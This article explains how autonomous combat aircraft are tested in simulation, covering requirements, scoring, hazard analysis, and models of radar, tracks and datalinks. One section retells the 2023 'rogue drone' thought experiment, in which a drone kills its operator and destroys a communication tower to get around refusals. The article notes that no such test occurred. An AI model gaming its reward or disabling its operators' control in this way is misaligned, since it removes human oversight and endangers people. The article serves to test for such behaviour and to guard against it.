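# Simulation testing of autonomous combat aircraft before they are fielded

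## Autonomous combat aircraft and why they are tested in simulation first

Simulation testing of autonomous combat aircraft means running an aircraft's decision-making software through many computer-generated fights before the aircraft carries weapons in service. Air forces have long simulated crewed fighters too, but those rely on the judgement of a pilot, whom the air force trains and examines separately. An uncrewed aircraft that picks its own manoeuvres, or proposes its own shots, has part of that judgement in its software, so testers have to examine the software along with the engine and the wings. Nearly all the fights available for testing it are simulated, and a central question is which claims about real combat they can support.

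### What the software decides and what a person decides

The best-documented example is the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet designed to fly with crewed fighters and take tasks from them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) lists air-to-air combat, ground attack, electronic warfare and reconnaissance among its possible missions, and cites an Air Force estimate that it would cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter. Two designs are in production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44 (the prototypes have a Y in front). The Air Force wants at least 500 aircraft of this first batch by 2032, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026).

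For now, a person decides whether to shoot. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons." In the same statement, a general describes the aircraft as able to carry out the firing sequence by itself within limits that the pilot sets. Both can be true because a person can give the order and leave the firing sequence to the software. Anduril described the FQ-44's first missile shot this way in TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. The software took in a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired. An order to engage still leaves open the route, the height and speed at launch, and perhaps the moment of launch, all of which strongly affect whether the missile hits.

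US policy classifies weapon systems by how their targets are selected. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, while an autonomous one can select and engage targets without further intervention. The Air Force calls its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) semi-autonomous, but a software update could make the same aircraft autonomous. The Congressional Research Service notes that future versions may react faster than human operators, which will be an argument for such a change. Test results for one version would not automatically apply to the other.

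An autonomous combat aircraft runs two kinds of software. Flight control software keeps the aircraft flying by moving the control surfaces and holding speed and height, and more advanced versions also take off and land. Mission autonomy software decides where to go, what to track and when to propose or take a shot. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026) describes a flight of more than four hours in which an operator on the ground sent mission commands to a YFQ-42A and a mission autonomy program from Collins Aerospace carried them out. General Atomics had already demonstrated automatic take-offs and landings with separate software.

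The U.S. Air Force buys the aircraft and their autonomy software separately. Its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists six companies eligible to supply the software, with a primary supplier due to be chosen by summer 2027. A government-owned interface standard lets any of their programs run on any compliant aircraft. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* describes a flight in which a YFQ-44A switched from one company's software to another's in the air.

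Testers can run the mission software against a model of the aircraft, with no aircraft present. But a program that times its shots well for an aircraft with one rate of climb and turn may time them badly for another. Each test result therefore applies to a particular version of the software on a particular airframe, and the software will change more often than any other part.

### One engagement, step by step

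Beyond visual range (BVR) combat is combat fought with radar and long-range missiles before the aircraft can see each other, typically, as *PoKER* (2026), a paper on predicting missile hits, puts it, over tens of kilometres. Take two fighters flying straight at each other from 100 kilometres apart, each at 300 metres per second. They close at 600 metres per second and would meet in under three minutes. (All the figures in this example are round ones, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.)

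The fight begins when one aircraft detects the other on radar, picks up the other's radar with its warning receiver, or receives the other's position from a friendly aircraft over a datalink. This gives it a track, which is an estimate of where the target is and how it is moving. The track contains errors and can drop out.

The next step is to identify the other aircraft. Nobody can see it, so the evidence is electronic: whether it sends a coded reply, what its radar return looks like, and reports from elsewhere. If identification takes 20 seconds, the two aircraft will be 12 kilometres closer.

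Next, the pilot or the software decides whether to fight, and against whom. In *Supervised Machine Learning for Effective Missile Launch* (2022), for example, the simulated aircraft's firing logic takes into account whether a friendly aircraft is already engaging the target.

The hardest choice is when to launch a missile, because its reach depends on what the target does afterwards. Suppose the missile averages 900 metres per second and has enough energy to fly 70 kilometres, which takes about 78 seconds. If the target keeps flying towards it at 300 metres per second, the two close at 1,200 metres per second, and a launch from 93 kilometres just succeeds. If the target turns and flees at the same speed at the moment of launch, they close at only 600 metres per second, and the launch has to come from within 47 kilometres. Engineers call the larger distance the maximum range and the region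 within the smaller one the no-escape zone. Between the two distances, whether the missile reaches the target depends on how the opponent reacts.

After launch, the aircraft usually has to support its missile by sending it updates on the target. A radar-guided missile such as the AIM-120, which both CCA types have fired in tests, relies on these updates until its own small radar can find the target. To supply good updates, the aircraft must keep the target in view of its radar, so it can turn partly aside but cannot turn away completely. If it launches from 60 kilometres and both aircraft keep flying toward each other, they are 30 kilometres apart when the missile arrives 50 seconds later.

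The last step is evasion, because the opponent has probably launched a missile too. The aircraft turns hard away, dives, releases decoys and tries to make the incoming missile lose energy. Evading early improves its chance of survival but makes it more likely to waste its own shot.

A dogfight, or combat within visual range, differs from beyond-visual-range (BVR) combat. The aircraft are a few kilometres apart or much less, the weapons are guns and short-range missiles, and each side can mostly see what the other is doing. Turning performance and the management of speed and height matter most, and each side must make decisions continually. In the BVR experiments in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026), the software picks a heading and speed and holds them for about five seconds. A fighter turning at 20 degrees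 a second would turn 100 degrees in that time, so the same program would be useless in a dogfight. Good aerodynamics is most of what a simulated gun fight needs to be realistic, whereas a simulated BVR fight depends on accurate models of radars, datalinks, jamming and missiles, and of what each side knows at each moment. Those are harder to model, and states keep the data secret.

### Three kinds of decision agent

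A decision agent is any program that chooses actions for a simulated or real aircraft. The oldest kind consists of scripted rules that programmers write after interviewing pilots. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) gives an example that amounts to "if an enemy is behind and close, jink." Each condition is scored from 0 to 1, and the rule uses the lower score. If an enemy scores 0.9 for being behind and 0.4 for being close, the result is 0.4, and with a threshold of 0.5 the aircraft does not jink. Larger scripts are often state machines, in which the aircraft is always in exactly one state and rules determine when it switches to another. The simulated pilot in *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (2021) has states for patrolling, committing to a target, aborting, and breaking away from a missile.

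A behaviour tree arranges such rules in a hierarchy that the program re-evaluates from the top at every time step. *BVR Gym* (2024), a software environment for training BVR agents, flies an F-16 this way, with actions that include evading a missile, guiding one's own missile and engaging an enemy. A small tree might have these three actions as branches, checked in that order. The aircraft evades if a missile is coming; otherwise, it guides its own missile if that missile still needs guidance; otherwise, it engages an enemy if one is in reach. The order of the branches determines the tactic. If the first two were swapped, the aircraft would keep guiding its own missile while another one flew towards it, and a tester could see this by reading the tree.

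The third kind, a learned policy, contains nothing comparable that a person can read. A policy is a learned rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. It is usually a neural network, a large formula whose adjustable numbers are set during training. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts in a simulator and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

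Dantas and colleagues, at Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica, trained a policy for two-against-two fights. Its inputs are relative angles, distances and speed differences, and its outputs are a heading and a speed. The main part of the reward is high when the blue aircraft point at the red ones while the red ones point away. If a blue aircraft's nose is 10 degrees off a red one, and the red one's nose is 150 degrees off the blue, that pair contributes (150 − 10) / 180, or about 0.78, and the program averages the values for the four blue-red pairs. A smaller term rewards a speed advantage over the nearest opponent. Air force pilots who watched recordings recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres, which nobody had written into the program.

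That reward has no term for hitting a target, though adding the probability of kill is listed as future work. A high score therefore shows that the policy reaches good positions as the formula defines them, and whether it wins must be measured separately. The Brazilian group also used the policy for only one node of a behaviour tree and left collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base to hand-written rules. This keeps most of the aircraft's behaviour open to inspection, which is sensible for any system that will eventually carry weapons.

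### Kinds of simulation and kinds of test

Military testers classify simulations by whether the people and systems in them are real or simulated. A constructive simulation has simulated people in simulated systems, so it can run unattended and faster than real time. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated systems. For example, FlightGlobal reported in January 2026 on an exercise in which US Navy F-35 pilots in networked simulators used touchscreen tablets to command several simulated collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs). A live test has real people in real systems. Tests commonly mix these types, an approach called live, virtual and constructive (LVC). In the FQ-44's first shot, a real aircraft fired a real missile at a simulated target.

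The scheme dates from a time when every aircraft had a pilot, and it fits an uncrewed one a little awkwardly. The real mission software can run in all three settings, while the aircraft, the sensors, the missile, the opponent and the person giving orders change from one setting to another.

Testers also distinguish tests by purpose. Developmental testing finds and fixes faults while the design can still change. Operational testing happens closer to fielding and checks whether the system will do its job under realistic conditions, with the kind of people who will use it. Simulation is used in both, but a wrong result is more serious in operational testing, because the aircraft may go to war with a fault that testers missed, whereas a false fault found during development wastes only an afternoon.

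### Why simulation comes first

The most obvious reason to test in simulation first is cost. Every live trial needs aircraft, fuel, crews and a range, and a live shot uses up a missile. Cost also favors simulation after CCAs are fielded. According to the Congressional Research Service, Air Force officials expect crews to train with them largely in simulators, so that the airframes fly less and wear out more slowly. The fleet would therefore accumulate real flying experience more slowly than a crewed fighter fleet does.

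The danger of real flights matters most for learned policies, because a policy acts more or less at random at the start of training and learns to avoid collisions partly by colliding.

The strongest reason to start in simulation is probably the number of trials needed. Dantas and colleagues trained each policy for 500,000 steps. If a step is one five-second decision, that is about 690 hours of combat, which their computers simulated in three to seven hours, depending on the learning algorithm. They repeated the training for four algorithms, two set-ups and five random starts, which makes forty runs and some 28,000 hours of combat before testing begins. Testing adds many more trials. Test cases come from the scenario space, the set of all starting conditions, force mixes, weather, threats and faults. Just six such factors with four settings each give 4,096 combinations. Flying each of them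 once, at one a day for 250 days a year, would take sixteen years.

Simulation also helps keep an aircraft's capabilities secret. When an aircraft uses its radar, jammers and datalinks over an open range, anyone listening has a chance to record their signals. FlightGlobal gives this as a reason for testing the F-35's classified systems in a simulator instead. Open-range tests expose a CCA's tactics in the same way.

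Finally, an air force can seldom obtain a rival's newest fighter to test against, let alone its missiles and jammers in working order. In a simulator, it can fight models of them every day. Analysts build these models from intelligence estimates, and running more simulations can't show how closely they match the real aircraft.

### The 2025 guidebook and its list of difficulties

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) is the fullest official account of how to test autonomous combat aircraft. The Pentagon's office for developmental testing issued it mainly for government test teams. It offers guidance, not orders, and its writers expect parts of it to date quickly. It covers military systems that act physically and independently, in the air or elsewhere, whether their behaviour comes from machine learning or from complicated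 hand-written rules. The guidebook separates autonomy, the delegation of a task to a machine, from artificial intelligence, which is one means of performing it. This distinction affects testing because a tester can measure a component by itself, such as how often a network classifies a radar return correctly, but has to judge an autonomous aircraft by what it achieves in a mission.

The guidebook attributes most of the difficulties it describes to the lack of continuous operator control. Without it, the machine itself has to observe, interpret what it observes, decide and act, across conditions that nobody can list in full.

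Testers cannot read the inner workings of a learned air combat policy, so they do not know how it will perform in scenarios they have not run. This is most of the problem in testing one. Success at launch ranges of 40 and 60 kilometres makes success at 50 likely but not certain, and provides very little evidence about performance at 50 kilometres with a failed datalink. It is also difficult to obtain realistic test data and keep it secure. Another difficulty is that responsibility for safety shifts from the user towards the designer, the developer and the tester, who must now foresee what a pilot would once have noticed.

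According to the guidebook, measures of how well people and autonomous machines work together are neither comprehensive nor mature. This affects every test result as long as a human approves every shot. In the head-on fight above, the opponent comes six kilometres closer if the pilot takes ten seconds to answer a request to fire, but a pilot who answers at once may not have looked first. A constructive simulation will miss both problems if its simulated pilot never tires and always replies correctly in two seconds. Testers also have no settled scale for scoring a real pilot.

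The first item on the guidebook's list is requirements, which it describes as often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. "The aircraft shall defend itself effectively" is too broad because no test result could clearly violate it. "The aircraft shall turn away within two seconds of a missile warning" is easy to test but too narrow, because an aircraft that obeyed it would stop guiding its own missile even when one more second of guidance would have led to a hit.

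## Stating the behaviour to be tested and how it will be scored

A crewed patrol can work from an order as short as "defend this airspace" because the pilots already know not to shoot down airliners or chase an intruder into a neighbouring country. Software has no such background unless someone writes it in or the training happens to reward it. The Department of Defense notes in its guidebook that operating plans traditionally leave many assumptions unstated because people can infer them, and that someone must spell them out for an autonomous system.

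Spelling out requirements can also go wrong. The guidebook's example is a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything. Engineers who know little about autonomy may write "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", and no arm can obey both. They may add a list of objects to avoid, which omits any that turn up later. Or they may delete every behaviour requirement as untestable, except one too general to tell the designer anything. The guidebook advises stating what the system must achieve, and specifying how only if the method itself matters. An air force that required its aircraft to fly ovals along a boundary because its pilots do would be testing whether the aircraft copies a habit, rather than whether it achieves its task.

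It helps to make claims about tasks, because a simulation can contradict them. An example is "two of these aircraft keep two intruders behind a line in nine fights out of ten, under these conditions". *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a handbook for Air Force testers, treats autonomy as a property of particular tasks over a limited time, never of a whole aircraft. It divides a mission into tasks, such as jamming a radar, and tasks into services, such as operating the jammer.

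Some aims are matters of judgement, for example that an aircraft should understand its surroundings well enough to act on them. Costello and Xu proposed a way to measure this in *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification*. They simulated an aircraft that relied on its sensors to locate a threat, degraded the sensors in a planned series of trials, and fitted equations that predict the position error of the combined track. Experts then judged how large an error would make a decision unsound. Test pilots have long used a similar method, the Cooper–Harper scale, to rate an aircraft's handling from 1 to 10 by working through a fixed series of decisions. The US Navy adapted that scale for automatic carrier landings, and a landing system must score 3 or better to be certified. Such a pass mark is still an opinion, but testers can set it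 before the trials so that the results don't influence it.

### An invented example: the boundary patrol

Two autonomous aircraft patrol a straight, 100-kilometre boundary that runs from east to west. They may fly only in a box that runs the length of the boundary and extends 60 kilometres south of it. Each carries two missiles. Two hostile fighters approach from the north and try to get past. A crewed friendly fighter is somewhere in or near the box, and an airliner follows a route 15 kilometres beyond its eastern edge. A commander on the ground has to approve each target over a datalink before either autonomous aircraft fires. A trial lasts 20 minutes. The patrol and its pass marks are fictional.

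| Claim | Measure | Pass mark | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patrol holds the boundary | Share of trials in which neither intruder gets more than 10 km south of the line | 90% overall, and 75% in each listed condition | Link working; full fuel and missiles at the start |
| It never shoots at the friendly fighter or the airliner | Launches at either one | None in the trials, and evidence that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000 patrols | All, including an airliner whose identification signal has failed |
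| It stays in its assigned airspace | Trials in which either aircraft leaves the box | None in the trials, and evidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000 patrols | All, including evasion of missiles |
| It holds fire when the link is lost | Launches more than 3 seconds after the last valid message from the commander | None in the trials, and evidence that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000 link losses | Dropouts of 4 seconds to 20 minutes, jamming, and links that fail in one direction |

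An intruder that turns back counts as a success under the first claim, because the air force wants intruders kept out and the patrol may manage that without firing. Trials with a lost link are excluded from this claim because the fourth claim forbids shooting in them, and a version that fired anyway would score better for holding the boundary than one that held fire. Testers should still run these trials and report the results separately, so that the commander knows how much holding fire weakens the defence of the boundary.

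To score the second claim, testers need to know what each aircraft really is. The simulator has this information, while the patrol's software has only tracks and the labels it has inferred for them. If testers scored launches by those labels, an aircraft that mistook the airliner for an intruder and fired would pass. The pass mark has two parts because a clean set of trials can't prove that the true rate is zero. It takes tens of thousands of clean trials to support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

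An aircraft may sometimes have to leave the box to survive. Suppose a missile comes from the west while an aircraft is near the eastern edge. The best escape may be east, out of the box and towards the airliner's route. Someone in the air force has to decide whether staying in the box matters more than saving the aircraft. In this example it does, and the patrol will sometimes lose an aircraft as a result.

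An aircraft can also be certain to leave the box while it is still inside. At 300 metres per second, a level turn at 5 g has a radius of about 1.9 kilometres, so an aircraft limited to 5 g that flies straight at the edge from one kilometre away can't turn in time. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, describe the same problem for a wingman that is still at the minimum safe distance from its leader but closing too fast to avoid a collision. They also separate required safety constraints from "soft" ones, which are only desirable. For the patrol, a soft constraint might be to start turning at least two kilometres from the edge. Counting breaches of it gives testers a warning even when departures from the box are too rare to count.

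The fourth claim depends on what "lost" means. In this example, the link is lost after three seconds without a valid message. Any earlier approval expires at that point, but an aircraft may keep guiding a missile it has already launched. A programmer will set these rules by accident unless someone decides them first.

The same version of the software has to pass all four claims, because an aircraft that circled in the middle of the box and never fired would pass three of them.

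### Separate scores for success and for prohibited events

Testers might want to measure success in several ways besides whether the aircraft hold the boundary. One is the exchange ratio, the number of enemy aircraft shot down for each friendly one lost. Over 1,000 trials, a cautious version of the software might shoot down 300 intruders and lose 50 aircraft, a ratio of 6 to 1, but let many of the other intruders through. A bolder version might shoot down 1,200 and lose 300, a ratio of only 4 to 1, but hold the boundary far more often. The number of missiles used also matters, because aircraft with none left can't engage a second pair of intruders. Trials have to continue past the first fight to capture this effect.

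An air force can reasonably trade these quantities against one another, for example by accepting a few more losses to hold a boundary better. It can't reasonably do the same with prohibited events, the outcomes that the aircraft must not cause. No improvement in the exchange ratio makes up for destroying an airliner. Combining everything into one weighted score would allow that trade, although a single number makes versions easy to rank. Here are two imaginary versions after 1,000 trials each.

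| Result, with points for each | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with the boundary held (+10) | 880 | 950 |
| Own aircraft lost (−5) | 300 | 240 |
| Missiles fired (−1) | 2,400 | 2,300 |
| Shots at the airliner (−100) | 0 | 3 |
| **Score** | **4,900** | **5,700** |

Version B wins comfortably even though it shot at an airliner three times. Raising the penalty to 400 points per shot brings B down to 4,800, just below A. But with one fewer shot, B would have scored 5,200 and won again, so the ranking now depends on a single rare event. B could also make up the points lost to its third shot by holding the boundary in a few dozen more trials. Under any finite penalty, enough points earned elsewhere can offset a shot at an airliner.

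The better procedure is to reject every version that causes a prohibited event and compare the others on their success rates. Unlike the weighted score, this shows that neither version is good enough, because B caused a prohibited event and A held the boundary in only 88% of trials, short of the 90% pass mark.

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), part of the Department of Defense's rules for operational testing, likewise tells testers to measure how often a system performs its assigned tasks correctly and how often it performs unintended ones. However, the manual excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature. Testers of a combat policy trained that way can use the manual's measures, but it does not give them an approved procedure.

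### The "rogue drone" story of 2023

The reward in reinforcement learning is usually a weighted score too, and a famous story describes what a bad one might lead to. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's account, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, he described a simulated test in which a drone got points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each strike. He said the operator sometimes refused, so the drone killed the operator. When its trainers took points away for that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send the refusals.

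No such test took place. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke", that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek also denied on 2 June that the service had run such a simulation (Navy Times, *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, 2023). Hamilton still called the outcome plausible and said the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to see that.

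The story is therefore not evidence of how any trained system has behaved, or of how often a policy would find such a workaround. As a thought experiment, it does illustrate a real mistake in stating objectives. The imagined trainers wanted the drone to obey the operator's refusal, but they penalised only one way of getting around it, killing the operator.

The story also assumes a strange design. The War Zone asked why the drone would merely lose points for attacking its own side when its designers could have blocked such attacks outright. Human approval can't have been a real requirement either, because nobody approved the attacks on the operator and the tower. Destroying the tower helps the drone only if it may fire when it receives nothing. The patrol's fourth claim says the aircraft must hold fire in that case, so if separate software enforces the rule, an aircraft that cuts its own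 link gains no extra shots. If the rule is only another penalty in the reward, testers have to check whether the aircraft cuts its link to get more shots. They can find this behaviour only in a simulator that includes a tower and a link that fails when the tower does.

### Finding prohibited events with hazard analysis

Testers need only common sense to prohibit shots at an airliner. To find less obvious events to prohibit, they can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that looks for dangerous commands as well as broken parts. Analysts first list unacceptable losses, such as the deaths of airline passengers, and the hazards, or dangerous states, that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what. In the patrol, the commander sends approvals to the mission software, the mission software sends commands to the flight controls and the missiles, and information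 flows in the other direction.

Next, they take each command and look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. The Department of Defense lists four kinds of unsafe control action:

- giving the command when it causes a hazard
- failing to give it when it is needed
- giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stopping it too soon or continuing it too long.

For the patrol, launching a missile is unsafe if the track that the commander approved now belongs to the airliner. Launching late is unsafe if the friendly fighter has meanwhile flown into the missile's path. Failing to launch may let an intruder through, which the first claim already covers. An aircraft must also guide its missile for some time after launch. If it stops too soon, the missile searches with its own small radar, and the first aircraft it finds may be the friendly fighter. This would break no rule in the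 table of claims, because the aircraft launched the missile at an intruder. The second claim therefore also needs a count of the missiles that home on the friendly fighter or the airliner at any time after launch.

The last step is to work out why each unsafe action might happen. For example, the tracking software might swap the labels of two aircraft that pass close together on radar. If the commander approves track 7 while that label refers to an intruder, it could refer to the airliner ten seconds later. Testers can therefore include trials in which tracks cross while an approval is pending.

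*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes an uncrewed aircraft that aborts its landing while short of fuel, even though no part has broken. The aircraft has no measurement of the wind at the runway, but it is flying slightly sideways at altitude, so its software infers a strong crosswind and follows its rule to abort. The operator has a report that the wind on the ground is fine and expects the aircraft to land, so does not order it to force a landing. If the operator asks for another attempt, the aircraft will abort again, with less fuel. A test of the rule "abort if the crosswind is too strong" could pass every time without revealing this problem.

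Bowers and Thomas also describe an analysis of the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet, before its first flight under the control of neural networks in July 2023. The analysts treated the networks as black boxes that could do anything at any time, so they didn't have to explain how the networks made decisions. They found that the aircraft's limiters capped the size of each command but did not stop unsafe combinations, or a series of commands that swung further each time. Testers who score commands one at a time would miss those too. The analysts also found that the remote pilot's "autonomy mode" indicator did not always mean that a network was in control. A patrol simulation should therefore record who or what was in control at every moment, so that testers can tell who or what fired each shot they score.

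By the Department of Defense's count, the work uncovered 50 more safety-critical issues after the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, and led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. This is a strong argument for the method. Bowers and Thomas recommend using it earlier, during design, because the aircraft was already fixed by the time of this work and some problems could only be patched with procedures. The method does not directly produce probabilities, and its quality depends heavily on who takes part. It gives testers a list of events to look for, but they still need simulation to estimate how often those events occur.

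### Defining the scenario space

A claim covers only the conditions its testers had in mind, so they have to write those conditions down. For the patrol, the scenario space includes the intruders' starting distance, height, speed, type and tactics, the positions of the friendly fighter and the airliner, the weather, jamming, the state of the link, and faults in the patrol aircraft. The Department of Defense estimates that there are billions to trillions of possible combinations of conditions for an autonomous system, so testers can run only a sample, even in simulation.

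Testers can describe a factor too coarsely or too finely. If the only settings for the link are "working" and "lost", no trial will include a link that carries the commander's messages to the aircraft but nothing back. If every dropout time, to the nearest tenth of a second, is a separate setting, testers will waste trials on differences that don't matter. Testers may also be tempted to shrink the space of conditions until the claims are easy to state and pass. If they assume that every airliner's identification signal works, the second claim becomes much simpler, but it no longer covers an airliner whose signal has failed, which is the case where a mistake is most likely.

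Software engineers measure coverage as the share of a program's code that has run during testing. The guidebook warns that this measure may not show whether a whole autonomous system has been tested adequately. It is nearly useless for a learned policy, because a typical neural network does the same arithmetic for every decision, so a single trial can run all of its code.

Developers should not see all the test cases, because they could tune the software to pass them. The Department of Defense's manual requires an independent set of test data that developers never receive and that includes examples unlike those used in training. The patrol's testers can do the same by withholding some intruder tactics and combinations of faults.

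Finally, testers have to decide how often each condition occurs in the trials, because the overall success rate depends on it. Suppose the patrol holds the boundary in 97% of trials without jamming and 62% of trials with it. If a fifth of the trials have jamming, the overall rate is 90%, which meets the pass mark even though the 62% falls short of the 75% required in each condition. If four fights in five had jamming, the same software would hold the boundary only 69% of the time. Nobody knows the right mix in advance, so testers should report the rate for each condition along with the average, so that a commander who expects more jamming can recalculate the average.

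## Modelling the aircraft, sensors, weapons and communications

A simulation can show that a claim such as "the patrol never shoots at the airliner" is false only if it models whatever would cause the patrol to shoot. If the simulated radar always labels aircraft correctly, the patrol will pass the test even if its software handles doubtful labels badly. Fidelity is how closely a model reproduces the features of the real thing that matter to the claim being tested, so the same simulator can have high fidelity for one claim and low for another.

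### One time step

A simulator moves time forward in short steps. In one step of the boundary patrol, an aircraft's radar detects an intruder, its tracking software updates the intruder's track, and a message arrives with the commander's approval. The mission software commands a 20-degree turn, and the flight controls start to bank the aircraft. The simulator then moves every aircraft and missile to its next position, determines whether any missile has destroyed its target, records the score and begins the next step.

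The order in which a simulation handles events within a time step can affect the result. Suppose two fighters each have a missile due to hit the other in the same step. If the program handles the blue fighter's missile first and ends the fight at the first loss, blue wins every such exchange. The program can avoid this by letting all agents choose their actions based on the same snapshot and processing all hits together.

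Some parts of a simulation need shorter time steps than others. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes an open-source simulator in which agents decide every 0.4 seconds while the flight model advances by at most 0.02 seconds, so each decision covers at least 20 flight steps. A missile and target closing at 1,200 metres per second come 480 metres nearer in 0.4 seconds. If the warhead destroys anything within 10 metres and the program checks the distance only once per 0.4-second step, it will record nearly every good shot as a miss. With 0.02-second steps, the distance closed per step falls to 24 metres, and the program still records about one in six perfectly aimed shots as a miss. *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (2025) describes a simulator that runs 200 steps a second, which reduces the distance to 6 metres. Calculating the closest approach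 between steps solves the problem with less computation.

### Radar detection

The simplest radar model is a cone. *Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020) describes LWACS, a lightweight simulator from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, whose radar covers 120 degrees when searching and 30 degrees when tracking one target. The radar detects every aircraft inside the cone out to 100 kilometres, and none beyond that.

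A more detailed model calculates a probability of detection. Costley, Christensen and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity of Single-Pulse Radar Detection to Aircraft Pose Uncertainties*, give the standard formulas. The first is the radar range equation:

S = C × σ / R⁴

S is the strength of the echo compared with the receiver's noise, σ is the target's radar cross-section (how large it looks to radar), R is the distance, and C combines the radar's power, antenna size and other properties. Distance enters as a fourth power because the signal spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back. The second formula turns S into a probability of detection:

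P ≈ ½ erfc(√(−ln F) − √(S + ½))

F is the chance that noise alone causes a false detection. The function erfc equals 1 at zero and approaches 2 for large negative inputs and 0 for large positive ones.

If F is one in a million and the radar has a 50% chance of detecting a certain fighter at 100 kilometres on a single pulse, the formulas give a 99.8% chance at 80 kilometres and a 6% chance at 120. Because the drop is so steep, a cone with a sharp edge is a tolerable simplification of how detection depends on distance. But if the fighter turns so that its cross-section halves, the chance at 100 kilometres falls from 50% to 7%, and the cone does not model this effect.

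Costley and colleagues placed a simulated aircraft at points all around a surveillance radar, always 650 kilometres away and facing the same direction. When they modelled its radar cross-section as constant, the probability of detection hardly changed. With an ellipsoid model, the probability ranged from near zero to 0.7 depending on the viewing angle, and with a four-lobed model it ranged from 0.25 to 0.9. Real cross-sections have many more lobes, and engineers usually obtain them by measurement.

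These formulas leave out clutter, the echoes from the ground, sea or rain. A model can treat clutter as extra noise, as *Optimization of Radar Parameters for Maximum Detection Probability* (2021) does by counting the echoes from the same distance band as the target. The band is c/2B deep, where c is the speed of light and B is the radar's bandwidth, so a bandwidth of 1 megahertz gives a band of 150 metres. Simple jamming also acts as extra noise. A jammer's signal travels only one way, so it weakens with the square of the distance, while the radar's echo weakens with the fourth power. When a target carries its own jammer, halving the distance makes its echo four times stronger relative to the jamming. Simulating deceptive jamming, which creates false targets, requires a model of the radar's signal processing, and the details of that processing are secret.

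The detection formula is dated. *Armoured Fighting Vehicle Team Performance Prediction against Missile Attacks* (2021) points out that it approximates the Marcum Q-function, which engineers developed for lower-resolution radars. The study compensates by choosing settings that make detection likely at one kilometre, to match a manufacturer's figure. This makes the formula about right at one kilometre, but not necessarily at two.

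### Tracks, identities and messages

Tracking software joins separate detections into a track. At each step it predicts where the target should be and then corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + g × (measurement − prediction)

The tracking software corrects its predicted distance by a fraction, g, of the difference between the radar measurement and the prediction. If it predicts 50.0 kilometres, the radar measures 50.4 and g is 0.25, the new estimate is 50.1. A small g smooths out noise but makes the track lag when the target turns. The software must also assign each detection to a track, and can mix up two aircraft that fly close together.

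A simulator can give each agent the true positions of other aircraft instead of modelling its sensors. *BVR Gym* assumes that the enemy aircraft's location is known without interference, although it hides the position of an enemy missile after launch. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that the software that flew the US Air Force's experimental X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, in air combat trials also received the opponent's state directly instead of sensor data. That state may take fewer than 100 numbers, while real sensors can produce megabits every second. Search lists sensor problems that such an agent does not encounter, including false alarms from warning receivers, ambiguous radar measurements of distance and speed, and infrared sensors that lose a target against the sky.

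Telling friend from foe is even easier to oversimplify. In LWACS, aircraft can fire missiles only at opponents, so software tested there cannot shoot at a friendly aircraft. In BVR Sim, the agent usually decides only whether to fire, and the simulator picks the target from the eligible tracks, so a shot at the wrong aircraft would be the simulator's error.

A better model gives each track a label that is sometimes wrong, for example 10% of the time for an airliner whose identification signal has failed. The errors also need to last for a realistic time, because the cause of a wrong label is often still present a minute later. If the simulation draws a new label every 0.4 seconds, the mission software can remove most errors by taking the most common of the last twenty labels.

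LWACS scripts can also send and receive messages, but the commands have no settings for delay or loss. A simple improvement is to drop messages at random. Suppose the commander's station sends two messages a second and the link loses 10% of them independently. The patrol treats the link as lost after three seconds without a valid message, which takes six losses in a row. This would happen about once in 460 patrols of 20 minutes. If the same 10% were instead lost in twelve blocks of ten seconds, perhaps because a banking aircraft's wing blocks its antenna, every patrol would have twelve link losses. The average loss rate is the same in both models, but only the second loses the link often enough to test the hold-fire rule properly.

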